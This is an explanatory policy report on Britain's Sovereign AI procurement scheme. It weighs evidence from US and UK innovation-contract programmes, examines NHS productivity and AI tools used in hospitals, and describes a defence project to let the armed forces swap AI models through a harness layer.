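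The US Air Force's competitions are a closer match for the British scheme than the Department of Energy's grants, because the Air Force might become a customer and the Department of Energy was unlikely to. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two types of competition that the Air Force ran at the same time. In the conventional type, officials described the technology they wanted, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open type, which began in 2018, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

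The main analysis covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award, and it tracked them until January 2023. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, so it was hard for any one evaluator to secure an award for a favourite.

| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
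| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No significant effect |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

The open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional competitions. The estimate for military contracts has a wide margin of error, but the researchers got similar results when they changed their assumptions.

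Open competitions also attracted more companies from places like Silicon Valley, so they may just have drawn better applicants. To check, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had entered a conventional competition before trying an open one. Even in this group, winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, awards on more loosely worded topics also led to more patents. So how officials word a competition seems to matter in itself.

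This is probably because officials can't ask for a technology they don't know about. Anduril, now a large American maker of military software and drones, got its first US government contract through an open Air Force competition in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Anduril might have grown just as fast without the award, but it is the sort of new supplier the Air Force had hoped to find.

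The British challenges fall between the two types, and most are closer to the open one. The NHS challenge, for example, sets broad aims and lets companies decide what to build, which is far less specific than requesting a particular coating. The AI agent challenge is narrower because every company must address the same risks. Unlike the Air Force's open competitions, none of the four accepts ideas on other subjects.

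Sovereign AI could add a competition with no set topic and much smaller awards. Doubleword's £2 million would fund about 50 awards of the size the Air Force used in its open competitions, the equivalent of £38,000 each. That is too little to run a trial on hospital wards, but enough for a company to find out whether a hospital wants one. Britain should still expect weaker results than the Air Force got, because companies and investors were responding partly to the possibility of much larger US military orders.

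### Britain's own record

Britain copied the American programme in 2001 with the Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI). Officials redesigned it in 2008/09, according to BEIS (2017), the business department at the time. SBRI works much like the new scheme and pays the full cost of the R&D.

The most thorough evaluation is Steer Economic Development's *An Evaluation of the Small Business Research Initiative* (2022), which covers a programme that awarded £788 million between 2008 and 2020. It compared SBRI winners with randomly chosen companies with similar characteristics. The winners' headcount grew 9.4% more between 2019 and 2020, but the main analysis found no significant effect on turnover or productivity.

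This would be expected if companies had hired people to do the contract work but their sales had not yet grown. Steer measured productivity as sales per employee, which falls when a company hires staff before gaining customers. In several versions of the analysis, productivity growth was significantly lower among the winners.

The comparison was also weaker than Howell's. It included only 173 winners, many of them recent, and Steer had no list of applicants that had narrowly lost. Companies that enter government competitions are probably more ambitious than companies picked at random, so some of the extra hiring may have had nothing to do with SBRI.

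Steer Economic Development estimated that each £1 of public money produced between £1.53 and £4.07 of economic benefit. The lower figure comes from a survey of 237 winners, who together attributed £139 million of extra turnover to SBRI. Only 31% reported any increase, and a small minority of those accounted for most of the extra turnover. Steer reduced the £139 million to allow for projects that would have gone ahead anyway and for sales taken from other companies. It then scaled the result up to 1,454 companies, which gave a benefit of £575 million for a cost of £375 million.

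The higher figure, £4.07, relies on the extra jobs. The average winner in the analysis had 119 staff, so a 9.4% increase is about 11 people. Steer assumed that these jobs would last three years and counted each worker's entire output, about £65,000 a year, as a gain. But most of these people would probably have worked somewhere else. The true gain is how much more they produce than they would have in another job, so the figure is almost certainly much too high.

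Neither figure includes benefits to public services, because most departments had no data to give the evaluators. The public benefit can be quite different from the commercial one. Open Bionics, for example, used an SBRI health contract to develop the Hero Arm, a bionic arm for children. By the time of the evaluation, the NHS had not bought the arm, so most NHS patients had not benefited from the contract. But the company was selling it privately in several countries, and its revenue had risen from £100,000 to £800,000.

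The evidence for British grants is stronger. *Smart Grants Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2026) studied £531 million of grants to 1,688 projects between 2019/20 and 2024/25. It compared funded companies with high-scoring applicants that got no grant, and with companies that received their grants later. On average, a grant raised a company's annual turnover by 6% and its R&D spending by 7%. The grants also led companies to raise an extra £298 million to £358 million from investors.

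Each £1 of Smart Grants had led to £1.58 of additional private R&D spending by 2024/25. But by the time of the evaluators' survey in late 2025, 35% of the funded companies had stopped trading, compared with 31% of those turned down.

These results don't prove that grants work better than contracts. Barrett studied many more companies and so had a better chance of detecting a modest effect. Also, 61% of Smart Grants projects were at readiness level 3 or below, which is too early for the Sovereign AI scheme. But no British study shows that contracts make companies grow faster than grants do. The case for contracts therefore depends on what departments get out of them, which nobody has measured.

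### The claim to be "first-of-its-kind"

Healey and Narayan both described the scheme as "first-of-its-kind" in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. That claim is hard to accept because SBRI, which still exists as Contracts for Innovation, has brought British businesses more than £1.8 billion in public R&D contracts since 2008, according to UKRI's *Small Business Research Initiative announces new name*. That is ten times the Sovereign AI scheme's maximum budget.

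Public bodies have also bought AI through SBRI. In 2021 Ibex Medical Analytics responded to a Welsh government challenge to check prostate biopsies faster. The company's AI picks out urgent cases for doctors, and UKRI credits it with a 13% increase in cancer detection. The Cabinet Office has run its own version of SBRI, the GovTech Catalyst.

Sovereign AI differs from SBRI in accepting only startups and SMEs, rather than organisations of any size. The companies in Steer's cost estimate received about £234,000 each on average, which is less than the new scheme's minimum contract. Sovereign AI can also offer its winners investment and computing time. It resembles a larger, AI-only version of SBRI for small British companies. Ministers used the "first of its kind" label again in December for the hardware AMC, a year after Kendall had compared it to buying vaccines.

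The label's only harm is that it makes the lessons of SBRI easier to ignore. SBRI's evaluators struggled because departments kept poor records. Sovereign AI could avoid this by keeping every bidder's scores and tracking both winners and losers for five years. Researchers could then compare companies just above and just below the winning cutoff, as Howell did. The scheme will award too few contracts for precise results, but this comparison would still be more convincing than one with companies that never applied.

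### Companies that would have succeeded anyway

Judges naturally favour strong companies, which are also the most likely to succeed without help. Arondite, for example, was already growing fast and supplying the armed forces when it won its contract. The evidence from the American programmes is weaker for companies like this, because the benefits came mainly from awards to small, young companies that were new to government contracting. Awards to larger companies that won repeatedly seem to have displaced private investment, according to NBER's summary.

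The best British evidence on the other side comes from companies that lost SBRI competitions. When Steer Economic Development asked 425 of them what had happened to their projects, 59% said the project had stopped completely, 32% said it had continued in a reduced form, and only 8% said it had gone ahead as planned. Losers have less reason than winners to exaggerate how much the money mattered. But a cancelled project is not always a loss to the economy, because the engineers may have moved on to something better.

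The government's money may make little difference to a company with plenty of investors, but access to a real military or hospital setting could still help it a lot. Assessors should therefore ask each well-funded bidder what it would learn from the trial that it could not learn by spending its own money.

### The effect on competitors

When Kendall announced the hardware AMC, Sue Daley of the technology trade body techUK praised its ambition but warned against "unintentionally distorting competition", Smyth and Heikkilä reported. A British chip company that did not win a government order now has to compete for engineers and investors against three rivals that did. The performance standard could also favour one type of chip over another that would have been better in the long run.

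R&D contracts carry less of this danger because they are smaller and the government can fund several approaches to the same problem. But they can create companies that are good mainly at winning R&D contracts. Americans call these "SBIR mills", and the Air Force's conventional awards may have encouraged them by making winners more likely to win again. Sovereign AI could guard against this by asking repeat bidders how much they have sold to customers outside the scheme.

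### Whether the budget is too small

The government usually puts total public procurement at around £400 billion a year. The scheme's £180 million, to be spread over several years, is less than 0.05% of one year's total. It is also small compared with individual parts of the technology budget. Business Quarter valued G-Cloud 15, the government's latest framework for buying cloud services, at about £14 billion over four years. UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) cited an estimate that big American technology companies hold £8 billion of UK government contracts.

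The EC Expert Group on innovation procurement recommended that governments spend 3% of their procurement budgets on R&D. In Britain that would be about £12 billion a year.

Kendall accepted a similar criticism of the hardware AMC, saying that £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the UK. Kendall defended the scheme by saying that the government was showing leadership in areas where Britain could be among the best in the world.

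£180 million is a reasonable budget for finding out whether a hundred or so products work. The American results suggest that a programme's design matters more than its size, and that small awards can achieve more than large ones. But the budget is far too small to make Britain less dependent on American technology companies. Even if every pound replaced spending on an American supplier, it would cover only about 2% of that £8 billion.

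A bigger budget might not solve the problem either. Over several decades the EU created a series of special procedures for buying innovative products, but the EC Expert Group on innovation procurement found that cautious officials chose not to use them. The group recommended making all public procurement easier for startups instead.

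## What does the NHS challenge ask for, and what can AI do there?

The NHS challenge calls for AI that automates workflows, coordinates care or supports decisions. Sovereign AI wants these systems to cut costs, free up capacity and improve working life for staff, with "measurable system-wide efficiency gains".

Proposals should also support the 10 Year Health Plan, the government's 2025 strategy for the NHS in England. The plan would move care from hospitals into the community, from paper to digital systems, and from treating illness to preventing it. A company could therefore offer software that speeds up work on hospital wards or helps people stay well enough to avoid admission.

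The Cabinet Office named no NHS winner on 2 December 2026, and no NHS award has followed. The government has not explained why. Officials may still be assessing bids, or may not have found one good enough.

After the launch, in the Budget on 28 October, John Healey announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin", according to *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026). He also promised £140 million for British AI firms whose technology the NHS will use. That figure is close to the £146.8 million of chip contracts announced in December, so the money is probably for computing hardware, not hospital software.

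### How the NHS measures productivity

Productivity is output divided by input. The NHS's output is the care it provides, such as operations, appointments and scans. Its input is what it spends on staff, drugs, equipment and buildings, adjusted for inflation. NHS England, the body that oversees the health service in England, weights each activity by its average cost, so a complex operation counts for more than a routine appointment. If a trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services) provides 10% more care with 5% more resources, its productivity rises by 4.8%, because 1.10 divided by 1.05 is 1.048.

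The weights count a procedure the same whether the patient goes home that day or stays overnight, so a hospital that avoids the overnight stay looks more productive. But they also count a hip replacement the same however much it helps the patient. Similarly, AI that made diagnoses more accurate without changing the number of appointments would barely affect the productivity figure.

The government expects NHS productivity to grow by 2% a year. The historical average is about 0.6%, according to *Productivity plan* (O'Mahony, 2026), a paper for NHS England's board. Meeting the target would save £17 billion and return the NHS to its pre-pandemic productivity by the end of this parliament.

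Whether the NHS is on course depends on whose figures you use.

| Measure | What it covers | Year to March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | Publicly funded healthcare across the UK, including GPs | Up 0.6% | Up 0.7% in the year to June 2026 |
| NHS England | NHS trusts in England | Up 3.6% | Up 1.9% in April to June 2026 (provisional) |

The Shelford Group of large teaching hospitals calculated the NHS England percentages in *NHS Productivity & Finance* by averaging NHS England's monthly estimates. NHS England changed its method for 2026/27, so the fall from 3.6% to 1.9% may not be a real slowdown.

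The two organisations cover different services and use different spending data. The ONS advises against comparing their results directly. Still, a gap of three percentage points is larger than the yearly target, and it lets ministers and their critics give very different accounts of the same year. The ONS estimates are also uncertain. It put growth in 2025 at 1.1%, but past differences between its quarterly and annual methods imply a range from a fall of 3.6% to a rise of 5.7%.

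Healthcare productivity in 2025 was still 5.3% below its 2019 level on the ONS measure. Closing that gap would take less than three years at 2% growth a year, but nearly eight at the latest rate of 0.7%. Returning to the 2019 level would not make up for the growth lost in between. The NHS Productivity Commission estimated that the NHS would have been about 14% more productive in 2022/23 if earlier trends had continued, enough for roughly £20 billion of extra care.

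Ministers have credited AI with part of the recent improvement. In Clinical Services Journal's *Patients treated more quickly as NHS productivity rises over year*, the health department listed AI alongside changes to planned operations, outpatient care and emergency care. New surgical hubs also opened in the same period. Nobody has measured AI's contribution separately, and it may be small.

Productivity can also rise without hospitals treating more patients. In April to June 2026, King's, one of the London teaching trusts in the Shelford Group, recorded high productivity growth because it used 7.6% fewer resources while activity stayed broadly flat. Warner explains in *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?*, for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, that the NHS as a whole roughly kept to its 2025–26 budget, but partly because hospital activity grew more slowly.

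The national figures give a startup a target, but they can't show whether its software works. An improvement on six wards would be undetectable in statistics that routinely change by several tenths of a point when new data arrive. No contract of £1 million to £3 million could demonstrate a system-wide gain directly, so the company will have to measure its own trial, preferably against similar wards without the software, and then argue that the result would hold elsewhere.

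### Why saved minutes may not mean more patients

Suppose a doctor sees 12 patients for 20 minutes each in a four-hour clinic. An AI tool that writes the notes saves two minutes per patient, or 24 minutes in total. Each appointment now takes 18 minutes, so the doctor has time for a thirteenth patient. The software adds 1% to the cost of the clinic, and for simplicity we assume the extra patient adds no other cost.

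| What the hospital does with the time | Patients seen | Change in cost | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a thirteenth patient | 13 | Up 1% | Up 7.3% |
| Books 12 patients as before | 12 | Up 1% | Down 1.0% |
| Books 12 and cuts paid overtime worth 3% of the clinic's cost | 12 | Down 2% | Up 2.0% |

The software performs equally well in every row. The rows differ in what the person managing the booking system decides, and that person may not know about the trial.

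The second row could still be a good result. If the doctor used to finish the notes at home, unpaid, the tool has freed up time in the evening. Official statistics don't count unpaid hours as an input, so this benefit doesn't appear in them, though it might years later if fewer doctors resign.

A thirteenth appointment may not lead to quicker treatment either. If a third of the clinic's patients need an MRI scan and the scanner is already fully booked, seeing more patients makes the wait for a scan longer. Software helps most when it speeds up the step causing the delay, which in this example is the scan.

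Tools that make appointments unnecessary have the opposite problem, because they can save money while appearing to lower productivity. According to O'Mahony, NHS trusts provided about 53 million outpatient follow-up appointments in 2024/25 at a cost of £9.0 billion, or about £170 each. Suppose a department that normally holds 1,000 of these appointments has an AI system phone 400 of the patients instead, and its spending falls from £170,000 to £128,000. If the calls don't count as appointments, measured output falls by 40% while costs fall by 25%. Measured productivity therefore falls by 20%, even though every patient still received a follow-up.

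O'Mahony's paper acknowledges that technology that removes the need for care can make the activity figures "appear flat or decline". The figures would recover if the department filled the freed slots with new patients. But a company selling such technology should agree on a fairer measure before the trial starts, such as the cost per patient safely followed up.

### Writing notes, emails and discharge letters

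Automation has the most British evidence, especially for AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. The NHS calls this ambient voice technology.

Great Ormond Street Hospital led a study of one such tool, made by the London startup Tortus, at nine NHS sites in London. The sites included hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. In interim results covering more than 7,000 patients, direct contact between clinicians and patients rose by 23.5%, appointments became 8.2% shorter, and A&E departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

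These are measured outcomes, so they are more useful than a survey of how much time doctors think they saved. But the study was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference could have come from which clinicians took part or how busy their shifts were. The A&E result is also the least likely to apply elsewhere, because in A&E the next patient is already waiting and a doctor who finishes early can see them straight away. In a booked clinic, the same tool might produce the result in the second row of the table above.

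The NHS trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents and meetings, was much larger, but its evidence is weaker because staff estimated their own time savings. More than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations took part, and the health department reported in October 2025 that they saved an average of 43 minutes a day.

Forty-three minutes is almost a tenth of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. If all of it became extra care, these workers' productivity would have risen at once by nearly five times the NHS's yearly target. That seems unlikely. People asked how long a task would have taken without AI have to guess, and they may forget the time they spent correcting the draft. The trial covered only about 2% of NHS staff in England, so the national figures can't show whether this happened. Counting the patients each participating team treated would have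 been a better test, at least for clinical staff. For managers and secretaries, the health service would have to look for lower spending or faster paperwork.

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has piloted AI software that drafts discharge summaries, the documents a patient needs before going home. The software pulls diagnoses and test results from the medical record, and a clinician reviews the draft. The government announced the pilot in August 2025 but gave no results.

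Using AI to write discharge letters faster is worth trying, because shorter hospital stays explain around half of the NHS's productivity gains before the pandemic, according to an estimate by the NHS Productivity Commission. But a faster letter frees a bed sooner only if the patient is waiting for it. Some patients are waiting for a place in a care home or for help at home, so they won't leave any earlier.

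Hospital stays are already getting shorter. O'Mahony reported that between April and November 2025, emergency patients spent 1.8% fewer days in beds than a year earlier, and stays for planned inpatient treatment were 2.0% shorter. A startup that only compared its wards before and after installing the software would wrongly attribute this trend to the software, so it also needs to compare them with wards that don't have it.

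### Arranging appointments and following patients up

Missed appointments are a good target for AI because an empty slot costs nearly as much as a full one. Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust tested software from Deep Medical that predicts which patients are likely to miss an appointment. The trust can then offer those patients a more convenient time and arrange backup bookings. NHS England said in 2024 that missed appointments fell by almost 30% over six months. The trust prevented 377 missed appointments and saw 1,910 additional patients.

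The extra patients matter more than the prediction accuracy, since they show that the hospital used the freed slots. They outnumber the prevented absences five to one, so most of the gain probably came from the backup bookings. A simpler system that slightly overbooked clinics might have achieved some of that gain. A trial comparing the two would be cheap and would show what the AI adds.

Buckinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust uses an AI assistant called Dora to phone patients three weeks after straightforward cataract surgery. Nurses first decide which patients are suitable. Dora asks standard questions about symptoms, answers common queries and asks whether the patient wants surgery on the other eye. The hospital team then decides whether the patient needs another appointment.

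O'Mahony says most patients find the calls simple and convenient, but gives no figures for appointments or money saved. There is better evidence on accuracy from a study of 225 cataract patients, published in 2024, in which eye specialists supervised Dora's calls and made their own judgements. Dora correctly flagged 94% of the patients who needed more attention (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not (its specificity). Even with unnecessary follow-ups for the other 14%, the hospital would have far fewer appointments than if it saw everyone. The missed 6% are the greater worry, although patients can contact the hospital themselves if their eyesight gets worse.

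Coordinating care across several organisations is harder because each keeps its own records. The main national system for linking them is the Federated Data Platform, supplied by the American company Palantir. City AM's *London launches ‘world-first’ care AI lab to tackle NHS pressures* reported that more than half of NHS trusts use it, and that it has been credited with helping them manage waiting lists better and identify patients at risk earlier. A British startup that wants to coordinate care will probably have to connect to this platform. That would be useful to patients, but it would fit poorly with Sovereign AI's aim of reducing reliance on foreign technology companies.

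### Helping clinicians decide

A randomised trial of an AI stethoscope is the most rigorous British test of a decision tool in this group, and its results are the most discouraging. The stethoscope records heart sounds and electrical signals, and AI checks them for signs of disease. Researchers at Imperial College London and Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust gave it to 96 GP practices and compared them with 109 practices without it.

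Patients examined with the device were 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure within a year as similar patients elsewhere. But doctors may have used it mainly on people they already suspected of having heart trouble. Across all patients at the practices with the device, there was no clear rise in diagnoses. By the end of the year, about 70% of those practices had stopped using it or rarely used it.

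The algorithm may have been fine. GPs had to fetch another device and fit its results into a ten-minute appointment, and many evidently decided it wasn't worth the trouble. A three-month demonstrator might not have revealed this, since enthusiasm is highest at the start. The scheme's longer contracts, such as Doubleword's 18 months, leave enough time to see whether staff keep using a product after the company's engineers leave.

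AI can also sort patients by urgency. At Groves Medical Centre, a GP practice in Surrey and south-west London, patients describe their problem online and software from Rapid Health offers them a suitable appointment. An evaluation found that the wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to 3. This is a large improvement in something patients care about, but it comes from one practice that reorganised its booking as part of the project. The gain could have come from the new booking rules as much as from the AI's sorting.

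### What a company must do before testing on a ward

After a company wins a contract, it and the hospital must still satisfy health-specific rules before the software can be used on patients. Founders who have sold only to banks or retailers may find this the slowest part of the project.

Clinical safety comes first, and the NHS has one standard for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that use it (DCB0160). Both the manufacturer and the organisation have to appoint a clinician trained in safety, list what could go wrong, and show how they have reduced the risks. For example, an AI note-taker could leave an allergy out of a draft, so the company might display allergies separately and require the doctor to confirm them. The hospital has to do its own assessment because software that is safe in a quiet clinic can be dangerous in a crowded A&E department.

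Software that helps diagnose, monitor or treat patients is usually a medical device under British law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices. Manufacturers of class I devices, the lowest-risk group, declare that their product meets the requirements and register it. Dora is in this class. Higher-risk products need an assessment by an independent approved body, which can take many months.

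Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what it is for. A program that assigns porters to wards is not a medical device, while one that recommends which patient to treat first probably is. NHS England's 2025 guidance says the medical device rules may not apply to a tool that only transcribes speech, but are likely to apply to one that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation. Adding a single feature, such as summarisation, could therefore bring a startup's product under the rules.

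An unfinished medical device can still go through a trial. The manufacturer normally has to notify the MHRA at least 60 days before a clinical investigation of a device without the usual approval, and an ethics committee has to agree. Because the scheme accepts laboratory prototypes, a company that starts the NHS challenge with one might spend the first half of its contract preparing it for use on a ward. The company could save time by first running the software silently, with its predictions hidden from staff, to check its accuracy without affecting anyone's treatment.

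Health records get extra protection under data protection law. The hospital usually remains responsible for the data, and the company processes it on the hospital's instructions. Before the trial, the hospital and the company must assess the privacy risks and agree on what the company may do. Permission to use a patient's record for that patient's care does not automatically let the company train its next product on the record. The NHS also expects suppliers to pass a yearly data security assessment.

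The last requirement is a connection to the hospital's patient record system. Without one, a nurse has to copy information between two screens, which may make good software look like a waste of time in the trial. Building the connection can require help from the record system's supplier, which may sell a competing AI product and have little reason to hurry. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government require suppliers to follow common information standards, which should help eventually.

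O'Mahony says NHS organisations have wide freedom to choose their own systems and procedures, which makes it "complex and expensive" to integrate new services. A startup that passes every check at one hospital may have to repeat some of them at the next. Sovereign AI could help more by securing three or four willing hospitals before the contract begins than by adding another £500,000 to the price.

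### What staff and patients worry about

Doctors' most immediate concern is that AI will write something false or omit something important. The usual answer is to have a clinician check every draft, which works only if the clinician reads carefully. Careful reading takes up some of the time the tool saved, and a doctor who has seen 200 correct notes may stop reading closely. Trials should therefore record how many errors remain in the final notes, as well as how quickly staff approve them.

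Unapproved software has made this worse. In June 2025 NHS England warned trusts and GPs about note-taking products that didn't meet its standards. Some clinicians were already using them, which showed how much doctors wanted the technology. Startups that have done the safety work also have a reason to want stricter enforcement, since they compete with companies that skipped it.

O'Mahony admits that the NHS has too often introduced technology "only to create duplicative processes and increase admin time". The proposed answer is to remove the old process when the new one arrives, and to change payments and rules to encourage hospitals to do so. But a careful hospital will keep the old process as a backup during a trial, so staff may do everything twice for several months. The trial can then understate the eventual benefit and annoy the staff whose support it needs.

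Another concern is that raising productivity could mean making staff work harder. NHS England says it does not want staff to work harder or longer, and points to better computer systems that give clinicians more time for patients. But if managers fill all the saved time with appointments, doctors will lose the short pauses that paperwork used to provide, and their days will be more tiring. Sovereign AI wants both freed capacity and a better experience for staff, so a bidder would be wise to say how it would divide the saved time between them.

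Polling by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, found broad support for digital tools that improve access to services but more caution about AI-led care, especially clinical decisions, City AM reported. This favours scheduling and follow-up tools for the first contracts, even if diagnostic tools could eventually do more good. It also suggests patients should be told plainly when AI is involved and offered another way to get care.

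Privacy concerns often focus on who supplies the technology. Wes Streeting, a former health secretary who is now Defence Secretary, called some remarks by Palantir executives "pretty abominable" but defended the company's software as critical to the NHS. Healey's answer in the Budget was to keep sensitive health data in British data centres. That protects against some risks, but a foreign company can run a data centre in Britain, and the location will do little to reassure patients who distrust the company. A British supplier would meet this objection more directly, provided it stays British and its software is good enough that hospital staff want to use it.

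## What does the defence challenge ask for, and what will Arondite build?

The defence challenge's full name is "Integrate AI at pace across Defence mission environments", according to Government Business' *Government launches competition to use AI to fix public services*. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants open, secure and modular AI that runs in vehicles, in the field and on equipment carried by soldiers on foot. It must work at every classification level and on networks that often drop out.

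An "open" system has published interfaces, so other companies can build parts that connect to it, and a "modular" one lets the MOD replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Neither word means that the public can inspect the software.

### Why AI is hard to run at the front

A soldier whose radio is jammed can't reach the data centre that an office chatbot relies on, so the AI model has to run on whatever computer is nearby.

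A device's memory limits which models it can run. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and can run on a good tablet. A model with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, which requires a powerful computer in a vehicle, and one with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes, which requires a server room.

Power is the other constraint for anyone on foot. Suppose a small computer draws 60 watts and the soldier carries 150 watt-hour batteries weighing 1.2 kg each. Each battery lasts two and a half hours, so running the computer for 24 hours takes ten of them, or 12 kg. The *AI Joint Challenge* from Singapore's Open Innovation Network deals with this by measuring the energy each answer uses and how much accuracy a model loses when engineers shrink it.

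The MOD already buys hardware for these conditions. BlackTree Technologies has an £86 million contract for radios, headsets and tablets that run AI on the device, according to the IET's *Ministry of Defence rolls out AI-enabled field gear*. The Army also wants field headquarters computers that can handle SECRET material in "degraded, disconnected and denied environments", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Army next generation deployable edge, computation, and storage capability*.

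Lost connections cause trouble even when the model runs locally. One headquarters may have seen a bridge destroyed an hour ago while another, cut off since morning, still shows it as intact. A model in the second headquarters will plan a route across it. The software has to show how old each piece of information is and resolve the contradictions when the two headquarters reconnect.

Classification deliberately separates the data. British government information is OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and the more sensitive levels have their own networks. A model that could read everything would give the best answers, but its summary of a SECRET report would usually be SECRET too, so a soldier could not use it on an OFFICIAL tablet. Each new model also has to be added to each network separately. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026),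 a June letter to staff, defence leaders said they would aim to make the most advanced models available at all classifications.

The same letter promised a way of buying AI that avoids dependence on one supplier. A supplier can raise its prices, go bankrupt or withdraw a model, and its government can restrict exports, as Di Cooke pointed out in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a September 2026 brief for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Cooke found that the MOD's standard contract terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and don't properly cover training data or model weights, the parameters that make a model work.

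### What Cobalt does and who uses it

Will Blyth, a former British Army officer, and the engineer Rob Underhill founded Arondite in London in December 2023. Its main product, Cobalt, is "mission orchestration" software, which connects sensors, uncrewed vehicles and data feeds so that a commander can see and direct them from one place.

For example, a commando unit watching a fjord might have a drone, a radar on a ship and a motion sensor on the shore, each from a different manufacturer and with its own screen. If all three detect the same boat, someone has to notice that the dots on the three screens are one boat. Software like Cobalt can show the boat on one map and let the operator send the drone for a closer look.

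The Royal Navy, the Army's 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use Cobalt. The Commando Force is the new name for 3 Commando Brigade, according to the Royal Navy's *New era begins as 3 Commando Brigade to be officially known as* (2026), published in June. In November, three weeks before Arondite won its R&D contract, the Navy agreed to put Cobalt on the Commando Force's systems. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) described the deal only as "multi-million pound". Arondite put it at about £6 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Britain Bought the Glue* (2026).

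Chapman (2026) reported in *Arondite to equip UK Commando Force with Cobalt AI software* that Norwegian units will test Cobalt alongside the commandos during future deployments. Arondite is also working with the defence company Babcock to develop autonomous systems for navies (Biggs, 2025).

All this suggests that military users find Cobalt worth having. It doesn't show how much faster or better they make decisions with it. Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, said it would give commandos "a decisive edge", but that was a prediction he made when announcing the purchase.

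### What Sovereign Harness adds

Arondite's project, Sovereign Harness, will add two AI capabilities to Cobalt. A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it instructions and data, connects it to other tools, and checks or records its output. The Cabinet Office says the contract will let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

The other capability may be a planning tool. BriefTea's *British AI firms win first defence contracts under £180m scheme*, a short news item that credits the government's release, says the contract is for a tool that generates military options. A planner might enter the position of two companies of marines, the tides and the likely location of enemy radar, and get back three ways to reach an objective, with the risks of each.

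Arondite's own account is less detailed. Wraight reported Blyth as saying that Britain and its allies "need to out-pace and out-adapt the threats they face". This explains why a unit would want to change models quickly, but not how the harness will work.

Neither Arondite nor the government appears to have published the contract's length, the models Arondite will use or the criteria for success. The government published a length and a target for Doubleword's contract. Secrecy is reasonable for some military details, such as where a unit will test the software, but it is harder to justify for a target like "replace a model within two weeks with no loss of accuracy", because an enemy would learn almost nothing from it.

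A layer between applications and models is a well-known design. Without one, each application has to be written for a particular model. To let six applications use any of four models, a headquarters would need 24 connections. With a layer, each application connects once and sends its requests in a standard form, and each model gets one connector, so the headquarters needs ten connections. When a new model arrives, engineers write one more connector and don't have to change the applications.

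But the layer creates a new dependence, because the MOD could change its models easily and still be unable to replace Cobalt. The government's licence may not help much, because Cobalt is background IP. CSIS recommends contract terms that would help, requiring suppliers to provide tools for moving to another system and to leave copies of the essential files with a neutral third party in case the supplier fails or refuses access. A published standard for the connectors would also let a rival replace Arondite's layer. The companies that make the vehicles may also compete with Arondite. Nexithon Technologies noted that the German manufacturer Rheinmetall has put the programming interfaces for its Battlesuite software on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

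### Replacing one model with another

Suppose a commando headquarters plans with model A, and a newer model B looks better. Nobody outside the project knows Arondite's procedure, but a careful replacement would go roughly like this:

1. Officials check model B's licence, who trained it, and which countries' laws could restrict its use.
2. Security staff scan the files and carry them onto the classified network.
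3. Engineers compress model B to fit the headquarters' computers and write its connector. They also rewrite the instructions, because wording that worked well with model A may not work with model B.
4. Testers give both models the same saved planning problems, including some with jammed, missing or false data.
5. Planners try model B in an exercise, while model A continues to do the real work.
6. A responsible officer approves the change. Engineers then switch over one unit at a time and keep model A installed in case they need to go back.

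The harness mainly speeds up the third step. The fourth is where a quick replacement could go badly wrong, as these invented results show.

| Test problems | Acceptable plans from model A | Acceptable plans from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 450 with normal data | 416 (92%) | 439 (98%) |
| 50 with jammed or missing data | 44 (88%) | 36 (72%) |
| All 500 | 460 (92%) | 475 (95%) |

Model B has the higher total score, but it does much worse when communications are failing, which are the conditions a headquarters at the front would face. A sensible commander might use model B in barracks and model A in the field. Letting commanders keep both models could be one of the harness's most useful features.

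The MOD has rules and some tools for this kind of testing. Its AI directive, JSP 936, requires tests across the conditions a system was designed for, at the edges of those conditions and beyond them, plus further checks whenever someone modifies a model. The MOD's *Launching the AI Model Arena* described a pilot platform for comparing up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. CSIS wants the MOD to fund the arena permanently and link its results to the monitoring of systems already in use.

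Testing will probably take longer than making the connection. Knighton wants the armed forces to exploit new models "every six months or quicker", according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. If a better model comes out every six months and each takes four months to test, troops will always be using a model that is four to ten months old. Cutting testing to one month would reduce that to one to seven months.

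CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on new data for the same job. A change of architecture would still need the full process. Replacing one company's model with another's would probably count as one, so the replacements Arondite's project is supposed to make easy are the least likely to qualify for the faster route. The MOD could save time by keeping a large set of test problems ready and automating the scoring, but people would still have to judge whether the plans were good.

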